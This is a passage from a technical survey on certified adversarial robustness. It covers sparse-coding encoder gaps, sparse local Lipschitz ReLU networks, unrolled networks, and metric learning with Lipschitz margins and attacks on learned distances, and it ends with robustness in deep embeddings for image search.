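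The encoder gap may not have been necessary for this dictionary. The dictionary had 256 columns for 784 pixels, and the training loss included a penalty that pushed the columns towards orthogonality. If no column is a linear combination of the others, the smallest singular value $\sigma$ of $D$ is positive. Since the reconstruction never changes by more than the input does, the encoder then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ everywhere, with no limit set by $\lambda$.

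In the identity example, relying on the encoder gap makes the certified radius much smaller. Suppose the two code entries are the scores of two classes. The score gap is 1.5 and $c_W=\sqrt2$. With $s=1$, the encoder gap limits the certified radius to 0.2. The ordinary certificate for a 1-Lipschitz encoder gives 1.06, and the boundary is 1.34 away. The encoder gap is useful when the dictionary has more columns than the input has coordinates, because a global Lipschitz constant can then be very large. The MNIST experiment does not cover that case.

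Sulam and colleagues also bound the generalisation error under attack. Their proof replaces the trained dictionary and classifier with the nearest pair from a finite list and shows that the codes change little, even on attacked inputs. For $p$ columns in $d$ dimensions, $m$ examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the leading term is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,p}{m}\,\ln\frac{3m}{2\lambda(1-\eta_s)}}.$$

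The size of the attack appears only in a smaller term that falls as $1/m$, so robustness adds little to the bound when the theorem's conditions hold. One condition is that the encoder gap exceeds $2\nu$ on every training example, and the required number of examples grows without limit as the smallest gap approaches $2\nu$.

For the MNIST dictionary with 60,000 examples, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\eta_s=0.5$, the leading term is 6.8, which is far too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 450 million examples.

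### Sparse local Lipschitzness

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, apply the same reasoning to ordinary ReLU networks. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is inactive if $w\cdot x+b$ is negative, and it stays inactive until its input has moved by at least $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$. At each layer they select the neurons that are furthest from switching on. Within some radius these neurons output zero, so one can delete their rows from the weight matrix, and the matching columns from the next, before computing spectral norms. They call a map sparse local Lipschitz at an input if, within some radius, a chosen set of its outputs stays at zero and a local Lipschitz bound holds.

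Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons, both with weights $(1,0)$, one with bias 0 and the other with bias $-3$. Its weight matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt2$. At the input $(2,0)$, the second neuron's value before the ReLU is $-1$, so it stays inactive for any change to the input shorter than 1. Within that distance only the first neuron is active, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1.

If $\ell$ is the product of the reduced norms and $A$ is the last weight matrix, the certified radius is the smaller of $\Delta/(2\|A\|\ell)$ and the radius within which the selected neurons stay inactive. Selecting more neurons reduces $\ell$, which increases the first quantity, but it also reduces the second, and a binary search finds the best compromise. The other neurons can switch on or off, so a neuron close to its threshold does no harm if it is treated as active. The 2 in the formula could be $\sqrt2$,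 as in the standard certificate, which would increase some radii by up to 41%.

In typical settings, the local constants were two to three times smaller than the global bound. Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In the MNIST network, at most half of the neurons in a layer were active for any validation digit. They compared their certificates with those of FastLip and RecurJac, which bound the entries of the Jacobian near each input. RecurJac certified the most inputs when training included no orthogonality penalty. With the penalty, their method was the best on MNIST and among the best on SVHN, and it was considerably faster.

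A gain of two or three would still leave a bound like AlexNet's 5.6 million too large to be useful. Muthukumar and Sulam point out that the gain could be much larger in deep networks if the reduced matrices contract distances while the full ones expand them. Their experiments cover only fully connected networks and leave convolutional networks and ImageNet to later work.

The method helps less with networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design. Deleting some rows of an orthogonal matrix leaves its spectral norm at 1, so the norm can fall only if columns are deleted too. Many of these networks also replace the ReLU with GroupSort or the absolute value, which do not switch neurons off. This may be one reason the largest certified networks draw little on sparse coding. No sparse-coding certificate has approached the scale of LipNeXt.

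Like the bound for dictionaries, the generalisation bound has a main term that grows with the number of weights. The MNIST network has about 647,000 weights and 55,000 training examples, so the bound is above 1. Muthukumar and Sulam attribute this weakness to their method of proof and expect that other techniques could remove it. The size of the attack again affects only a term of order $1/m$, whereas in some earlier bounds it affected a term of order $1/\sqrt m$.

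### Unrolled networks

The iterative algorithm for the Lasso starts from $z_0=0$ and repeats the step

$$z_{t+1}=S\!\left(z_t+\tfrac1c\,D^\top(x-Dz_t)\right),$$

where $S$ moves every entry towards zero by $\lambda/c$ and $c$ is at least $\|D\|^2$. Each step consists of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, like a network layer. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed in 2010 to fix the number of steps and train the matrices, which gives an accurate code in far fewer steps. Engineers call such a network unrolled or unfolded. The basis pursuit layers of Romano and colleagues are of this kind, and without the extra iterations they reduce to ordinary ReLU layers. For compressed sensing, one replaces $D$ with the product of the measurement matrix and the dictionary, and a final layer turns the code into an image.

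Without training, an unrolled network is fairly insensitive to its input. A step never increases the distance between two codes, and a change to the input adds at most $\|D\|/c$ times its length to that distance. After $T$ steps the Lipschitz constant is at most $T\|D\|/c$, which grows only linearly with depth. Training can break this linear bound. If the learned matrix stretches codes by 10% per step, the bound after 25 steps is about $98\|D\|/c$ instead of $25\|D\|/c$.

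The encoder gap does not directly certify an unrolled network either, because the proof relies on the exact Lasso solution. Sulam and colleagues trained with 25 iterations of the algorithm, but at test time they used it only to find the active columns and then solved for the code exactly.

Arash Behboodi, Holger Rauhut and Ekkehard Schnoor bounded the generalisation error of networks that unroll an iterative algorithm for the Lasso. Under suitable conditions, their bound grows only logarithmically with the number of layers. Vicky Kouni extended this work to attacked inputs in *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025). Kouni's bound depends on how well the losses of a family of networks on attacked inputs can fit random signs, and it covers one-step gradient attacks of limited Euclidean length. In the experiments, additional parameters could make the networks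 more robust.

Kouni's result bounds only the generalisation error, so a network that omits faint lesions from every scan can still satisfy it. It also gives no certificate for a particular image, and a multi-step attack could cause larger errors than the attack it covers.

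## Metric learning and the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. The Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, although only some differences between images affect their class. Metric learning uses labelled examples to find a distance that places examples of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier can then give a new input the label of the closest training example, and an image search engine can rank results by their distance from the query.

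### Learning a distance

The simplest methods learn a matrix $G$ and measure the distance between two inputs after applying it:

$$D(x,x')=\|Gx-Gx'\|=\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')},\qquad M=G^\top G.$$

Statisticians call this a Mahalanobis distance. Deep metric learning replaces $G$ with a network, whose output is the embedding of the input.

The contrastive loss trains the map on pairs of examples. If the two examples share a class, the penalty is $D^2$. If they do not, it is $\max(0,\,t-D)^2$, where $t$ is a chosen separation, so the loss stops pushing the pair apart once the distance reaches $t$. The triplet loss compares two distances from the same example $x$, one to an example $x^+$ of its own class and one to an example $x^-$ of another:

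$$\max\big(0,\;1+D(x,x^+)^2-D(x,x^-)^2\big).$$

Kilian Weinberger and Lawrence Saul's large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) method applies this loss locally. It pulls a few same-class neighbours of each example closer and pushes away examples of other classes that are nearly as close. Other examples of the same class can stay far apart, because a nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one close neighbour of the right class.

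The required gap of 1 means little unless the scale of $G$ is limited. Suppose the same-class example is at distance 1 and the other at 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.56. Doubling $G$ changes the squared distances to 4 and 5.76, and the loss falls to zero. Every example keeps the same nearest neighbour, but the map's Lipschitz constant doubles. Many methods limit this scaling by adding a penalty on the size of $M$.

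### The smallest constant that separates two classes

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, found an exact relation between class separation and the Lipschitz constant. Let $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the training examples with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and let $d(X_+,X_-)$ be the smallest distance between an example of one class and an example of the other. A function $f$ separates the classes if it is at least 1 on $X_+$ and at most $-1$ on $X_-$. In any metric space, the smallest Lipschitz constant of such a function is

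$$L^*=\frac{2}{d(X_+,X_-)}.$$

No smaller constant is possible, because $f$ must change by at least 2 between the two closest examples of different classes. The function

$$g(x)=\frac{d(x,X_-)-d(x,X_+)}{d(X_+,X_-)}$$

attains this value. Moving $x$ by some distance changes each of the two terms in the numerator by at most that distance, so the numerator has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. On a positive example $d(x,X_+)$ is zero and $d(x,X_-)$ is at least $d(X_+,X_-)$, so $g$ is at least 1, and the same argument works for the negative examples.

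If the classes are 4 apart and labeled 1 and $-1$, the smallest Lipschitz constant of a function that fits the labels is $1/2$. A function with this constant needs a distance of at least 2 to fall from 1 to 0, so the boundary is at least 2 away from every training example. This is the largest distance possible, since no boundary can be more than 2 away from both of two examples that are 4 apart and in different classes.

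The sign of $g$ is the answer of the nearest-neighbour classifier. This old method is therefore a large-margin classifier, which von Luxburg and Bousquet call a surprising consequence. Dividing $|g(x)|$ by $L^*$ gives a certified radius for any new input:

$$\tfrac12\,\big|d(x,X_-)-d(x,X_+)\big|.$$

There is no factor of $\sqrt2$ because $g$ is a single score. The result also covers objects that are not vectors, such as text strings, where distance can be the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. If every string of one class is at least 4 edits from every string of the other, no single edit to a training string can change its label.

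This generality makes learning slow. Von Luxburg and Bousquet measured how well functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant can fit random labels on $n$ points. In a $k$-dimensional cube with $k\ge3$, this ability falls only as $n^{-1/k}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many examples. Suitably bounded sums of distances to single points form a much smaller class of functions. Their ability to fit random labels falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

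*Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) describes the size of the full Lipschitz class as a fundamental bottleneck. Linear large-margin classifiers work well even in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, but the full class is hard to learn there because no finite number of small balls covers a ball of radius 1. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) shows that classification can be accurate and fast when the data are easier to cover, meaning they have a low doubling dimension. This dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius needed to cover any ball.

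### Separation in the learned distance

The relation between separation and the Lipschitz constant holds for any distance, including a learned one. But an attacker changes the input, so a large margin in the learned distance may not protect against small input changes. For example, the map $G=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ places two examples of different classes, at $(0,0)$ and $(0,\,0.02)$, a distance of 2 apart. The smallest Lipschitz constant in the learned distance is therefore 1, and each example lies 1 from the boundary. Yet changing the second coordinate of the input by 0.01 is enough to reach that boundary.

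Dividing the learned radius by the Lipschitz constant of the map gives a radius in the input space. Here the constant is 100, so the input radius is 0.01. Without this division, we can't say how large a change to the input a separation in the embedding protects against.

The two inputs in this example are only 0.02 apart, so any classifier that labels both correctly has a boundary within 0.01 of at least one of them, whether or not it uses the map. But a learned distance can also create a weakness. If the second example were at $(2,\,0.02)$, the boundary under the Euclidean distance would be about 1 away from each example. The map turns the difference between the examples into $(2,2)$, which gives both coordinates equal weight, so changing the first example's second coordinate by 0.02 is enough to reach the new boundary. The map increases the distance between the classes from about 2 to 2.83,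 but it makes the boundary about fifty times closer to the examples in input space.

No map can raise the certified radius of an input above half its Euclidean distance to the nearest training example of another class. A map with Lipschitz constant $L$ can stretch that distance by at most a factor of $L$, and the certificate divides by $L$, which cancels the gain. A map can still increase the radius by bringing examples of the same class closer together. Suppose a new input is 10 from the nearest example of another class and 8 from the nearest of its own. The Euclidean distance guarantees a radius of $(10 - 8)/2 = 1$. A map with Lipschitz constant 1 that reduces the 8 to 4 and leaves the 10 unchanged guarantees $(10 - 4)/2 = 3$.

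In *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2018) divide the distance between the classes by the diameter of the data, both measured in the learned distance. A larger ratio gives a better bound on the error on new data, and rescaling the map leaves the ratio unchanged. A second version divides by the sum of the two classes' own diameters, which rewards compact classes. Dong, Yang and colleagues prove that several well-known metric learning methods are special cases of maximising such ratios.

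A higher ratio does not necessarily make the classifier more robust. Let the first coordinate range from 0 to 1 in both classes, and let the second be 0 in one class and 0.02 in the other. The ratio is about 0.02 in the Euclidean distance and 0.89 after applying $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$. The learned distance makes the task much easier to learn because it magnifies the only coordinate that distinguishes the classes. But with enough examples, the boundary is still about 0.01 from each input in the Euclidean distance.

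### What training does to distances

Giryes and colleagues suggest viewing a deep network as a metric learner that works in stages. Unlike random weights, trained weights can place each layer's hyperplanes so that they separate different classes more than they separate members of the same class.

They looked for this effect in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they measured the distance to the farthest image of its own class and to the closest image of another class, first among the raw inputs and then among the outputs of the last convolutional layer. They then divided each output distance by the corresponding input distance. For CIFAR-10, they compared a random network with three networks trained for different lengths of time.

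In the random network, the ratios were centred around 1. Training changed the ratios of randomly chosen pairs only slightly, but it shrank the largest distances within a class and enlarged the smallest distances between classes. Both effects grew as training went on. On MNIST, the trained and random networks differed less. Giryes and colleagues attribute this to the classes already being well separated in the raw images. The ImageNet network behaved much like the CIFAR-10 network. Giryes and colleagues conclude that training mainly affects points near the boundaries between classes.

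This conclusion comes from measurements on trained networks, so it does not depend on the faulty distance formula. In the random network, the ratios were centred around 1 both within and between classes, so the histograms do not support the withdrawn claim that random layers already favour the classes.

The centre at 1 does not confirm the theorem either. With the weights that the theorem assumes, each random layer at least halves squared distances, so four layers would reduce distances to a quarter or less. The centre depends on the scale of the weights, so Euclidean ratios are hard to compare between a random and a trained network. The contrast within one trained network is better evidence, because multiplying all the outputs by a constant cannot shrink distances within classes while enlarging those between them.

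The measurements track extreme distances, not individual pairs, so the same-class image that is farthest at the output may not be the one that was farthest at the input. This is reasonable for studying class separation, since $2/d(X_+,X_-)$ also depends only on the closest pair.

These ratios are not enough to establish robustness to attacks. If training doubles an image's distance to the closest image of another class, the network must have at least doubled the distance between some pair of images, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2. After division by that constant, the guarantee is at most half the original distance. A histogram of output distances cannot show whether the network has used the available distance well or only magnified it.

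Training also widened the angles within classes, though less than those between classes. Giryes and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to shrink distances within a class, since layers distort distances more at larger angles. The corrected formula does not support that explanation. A random layer shrinks distances by a larger factor when the angle is wider, but the resulting distance still grows with the angle.

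The experiments vary the length of training but not the choice of examples, so they do not test Giryes and colleagues' hope that labelling mainly boundary points would reduce the number of examples needed.

### Learning from pairs

Even if a network separates the training classes well, the learned distance may fail on new examples. The usual bounds on generalisation error do not apply directly, because the training data are pairs or triplets. $n$ independent examples give $n^2$ pairs, but pairs that share an example are not independent.

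Bellet and Habrard (2012), in *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning*, solve this by extending the algorithmic robustness of Xu and Mannor to pairs. They divide the labelled examples into $K$ cells. The method is robust if the loss on any pair differs by at most $\tau$ from the loss on a training pair whose members lie in the same two cells. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalisation error is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

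$$\tau+2\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the sampling error enters once for each member of the pair. For triplets, the factor is 3.

They also show how the penalty on $M$ controls $\tau$. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus $c\,\|M\|_F$, and let $\ell_0$ be the largest loss on any pair when $M=0$. The solution can be no worse than $M=0$, so $\|M\|_F\le \ell_0/c$. If inputs have length at most $R$, cells have diameter at most $\gamma$ and the loss changes at most $U$ times as fast as the squared distance, then

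$$\tau\le\frac{8\,U R\,\gamma\,\ell_0}{c}.$$

The same penalty limits the map's sensitivity, although Bellet and Habrard do not use it for that. The spectral norm of $G$ is the square root of $M$'s, so the map's Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{\ell_0/c}$. With $\ell_0=2$ and $c=0.02$, this bound is 10. A stronger penalty therefore improves both the generalisation bound and the worst-case guarantee per unit of learned separation, but it may prevent the map from separating the classes.

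In the ten-dimensional example with 50,000 training examples, the term that depends on $K$ rises from about 17 to 34 for pairs and 51 for triplets. Bellet and Habrard accept that their bounds are loose, and use them to show that a method eventually generalises as the data grow, not to estimate its error. Other approaches give tighter bounds, but often for fewer kinds of penalty. Earlier bounds based on algorithmic stability, for example, do not cover penalties that make $M$ sparse.

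Bellet and Habrard also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. This weaker form requires the average loss on nearly every large test sample to approach the average loss on the training sample. That condition is close to the definition of generalisation, so the theorem gives little guidance on how to build a better method.

As with single examples, the original condition may fail for some pairs, which makes the bound slightly looser. This tolerance suits methods such as LMNN that train on selected neighbours instead of all pairs.

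### Preserving distances within small neighbourhoods

Huang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Discriminative Robust Transformation Learning*, a paper from 2015, turn this framework into a training method. "Robust" in the title refers to generalisation from few examples, not to attacks. Their objective has two parts, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The first is a metric learning loss that penalises same-class pairs for being too far apart and other pairs for being too close. The second takes each training example and its nearest neighbours of the same class and averages

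$$\big|\,\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|-\|x_i-x_j\|\,\big|,$$

which penalises the network $f$ for changing distances within small neighbourhoods.

Their theorem assumes that the network changes distances within each cell by at most $\delta$. If a cell has diameter $\gamma$, the outputs of two inputs in it are at most $\gamma+\delta$ apart. Replacing each input in a pair with another from its own cell therefore changes the distance between the pair's outputs by at most $2(\gamma+\delta)$. If the loss is $A$-Lipschitz in this distance, the method is robust with $\tau=2A(\gamma+\delta)$, and the bound of Bellet and Habrard applies.

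The proof uses only the part of the assumption that says the network does not stretch distances within a cell. It still holds if the network shrinks them, and a network that mapped each cell to a single point would give $\tau=0$. The theorem therefore supports limiting expansion, which a Lipschitz constraint would also do, but it does not explain why preserving distances should be better than shrinking them. The theorem also requires the limit to hold throughout every cell, whereas the penalty applies only to distances between training examples.

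In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues embedded two interlocking half-moons in 100 dimensions and learned a linear map back to two. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right on 93.35% of new points with the original data and 92.20% after pure metric learning. Accuracy rose to 98.30% when metric learning and distance preservation had equal weight. With a weight of 0.75 on distance preservation, accuracy fell to 91.55% because the training loss had risen too much, although the generalisation error was lowest there.

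The table gives their accuracies on MNIST with very few training digits. All the learned methods use the same convolutional network.

| Training digits per class | Raw pixels | Classification loss | Metric learning only | With local distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81.91% | 87.51% | 92.32% | 94.14% |
| 50 | 86.18% | 89.89% | 94.45% | 95.20% |
| 70 | 86.86% | 91.24% | 95.67% | 96.05% |
| 100 | 88.49% | 92.75% | 96.19% | 96.21% |

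The gain from preserving distances falls from 1.8 points to almost nothing as the number of digits grows from 30 to 100, which is consistent with the method reducing overfitting. However, Huang and colleagues write that giving more weight to local distances on MNIST lowered the training loss and raised the generalisation error, the opposite of what their theory predicts and of the half-moon result. Either they swapped the two trends in the text or the theory does not explain the improvement.

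They also tested whether a network could tell if two photographs show the same person. After training on 2,995 people with about 20 photographs each, the network reached 92.33% accuracy, against 90.28% for an earlier metric learning method and 88.72% for a classification loss. They tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the best, which favours their method a little. All the accuracies they plotted, including the one without the distance penalty, lie between about 91.4% and 92.4%. The penalty therefore adds at most about one point, and the rest of the gain over the earlier method must come from other differences in the loss.

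A companion paper, *Geometry-aware Deep Transform* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2015), uses angles instead of distances and treats each class as one region. If two examples of the same class have cosine $c$, their target cosine is $\lambda+(1-\lambda)c$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the target for two faces 60° apart is about 46°, whereas pure metric learning has a target of 0°. In a demonstration with 40 training examples per class, pure metric learning separated the training examples clearly but not the new ones.

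### Attacks on a learned linear distance

None of these methods aims at robustness to attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, tested whether learned distances make a nearest-neighbour classifier easier to attack. Consider an input $x$ with one example $x^+$ of its own class and one example $x^-$ of another. When an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the difference between the two squared distances changes by $2\,\delta^\top M(x^+-x^-)$, which is linear in $\delta$. The smallest change that makes $x^-$ as close as $x^+$ therefore has length

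$$\frac{D(x,x^-)^2-D(x,x^+)^2}{2\,\|M(x^+-x^-)\|}.$$

For the map $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, with $x=x^+$ at the origin and $x^-$ at $(0,\,0.02)$, the learned distance from $x$ to $x^-$ is 2 and the formula gives 0.01. If $x^-$ is at $(2,0)$ instead, the learned distance is still 2, but the formula gives 1. Dividing by the map's Lipschitz constant would guarantee only 0.01 in both cases. The formula is sharper because it uses the direction in which the two examples differ.

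With a full training set, an attacker has to move the input until some example of another class is at least as close as every example of the input's own class. For each $x^-$, the largest value of the formula over all $x^+$ is therefore a lower bound on the size of the attack, and the smallest of these bounds over all $x^-$ is a certified radius. Wang and colleagues' adversarially robust metric learning (ARML) trains $M$ to increase such bounds, using randomly chosen near neighbours to save time.

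For classifiers with a single nearest neighbour, they can also compute the smallest successful attack exactly. The table gives the resulting error rates on MNIST when an attacker can move each digit by a given Euclidean distance. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) maximises a smooth version of nearest-neighbour accuracy, and local Fisher discriminant analysis (LFDA) favours directions along which the data vary more between classes than within them.

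| Distance | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| LFDA | 15.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

LMNN improves ordinary accuracy by only a tenth of a point over the Euclidean distance but makes the classifier far easier to attack. The likely cause is the effect in the two-dimensional example. The loss rewards any direction that separates the training examples, even one in which they differ very little, and the map can magnify those small differences until they count as much as the large ones. An attacker then needs to change the input only slightly in that direction. LFDA is especially prone to this because it favors directions in which a class hardly varies.

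ARML has the lowest error in every column, so making the distance robust did not reduce ordinary accuracy here. Its advantage over the Euclidean distance is modest. At a radius of 1, it lowers the error by 5 points, and more than a fifth of the digits are still vulnerable.

Learning a distance sometimes improves robustness. On Splice, a set of DNA sequences, the Euclidean distance gives an error of 32.0% without an attack, compared with 13.0% for both NCA and ARML. Under attacks of size 0.1, the errors are 51.3% for the Euclidean distance, 25.2% for NCA and 23.3% for ARML. If the Euclidean distance is a poor guide to the class, a better distance can increase the perturbation needed to change the nearest neighbour.

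With 11 neighbours voting, exact attacks take too long to compute, and the bounds become looser. For LMNN on MNIST at radius 0.5, the certified upper bound on the error is 66.9%, while an attack using only the predicted labels produced an error of 12.1%, so the true worst case lies between the two. At radius 1, the same attack produced errors of 33.6% for LMNN, 10.4% for the Euclidean distance and 7.7% for ARML, so the order of the three methods stays the same.

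*Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach. It derives a formula for the nearest points at which a learned Mahalanobis distance would fail and trains the distance to push those points away from the training examples. Both methods rely on a linear map to derive their formulas. Wang and colleagues leave certified distances from nonlinear maps to future work.

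### Deep embeddings and image search

The basic certificate still applies to a deep embedding $f$ with a known Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose a search engine ranks one image above another because its embedding is closer to the query's by a gap $h$. Moving the query by $\nu$ changes each of the two distances by at most $L\nu$, so the order cannot change if $\nu<h/(2L)$. If an attacker instead moves one of the stored images by $\nu$, only one distance changes, so the order cannot change if $\nu<h/L$. With $h=0.2$ and $L=10$, these bounds are 0.01 for the query and 0.02 for a stored image.

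Many search systems also rescale each embedding to length 1, which can remove the guarantee. Near an embedding of length $s$, rescaling amplifies small changes by a factor of up to $1/s$, which grows without bound as $s$ approaches zero. The guarantee then requires a lower bound on the embedding's length before rescaling.

Ordinary embeddings are vulnerable to attack. Giorgos Tolias, Filip Radenović and Ondřej Chum showed in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019) that a query can look like a flower to a person but retrieve photographs of a tower. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), Mo Zhou and colleagues raised or lowered the rank of chosen images by altering either the query or the stored images. Their defence, which trains on attacked images, reduced the effect of all of their attacks but improved robustness only moderately.

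Metric learning can also defend an ordinary classifier. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Chengzhi Mao and colleagues observed that a strong attack moves the network's internal representation of an image towards the wrong class. They added a triplet loss that pulls the representation back towards the true class, which raised accuracy under attack by up to 4% over earlier defences. The triplet loss does not bound the network's Lipschitz constant, so the method gives no certified radius, and the improvement has only been shown for the attacks they tried.

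Training an embedding against very strong attacks can make it useless. If the network maps every image to the same point, all distances are zero and the triplet loss is exactly 1, whatever the attacker does. When attacks can push the average loss of a useful embedding above 1, training can lower the loss by making the embedding constant. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (2022), Mo Zhou and Vishal Patel address this by limiting how difficult the attack may make each triplet, so that the network can still reduce the loss by separating the classes.
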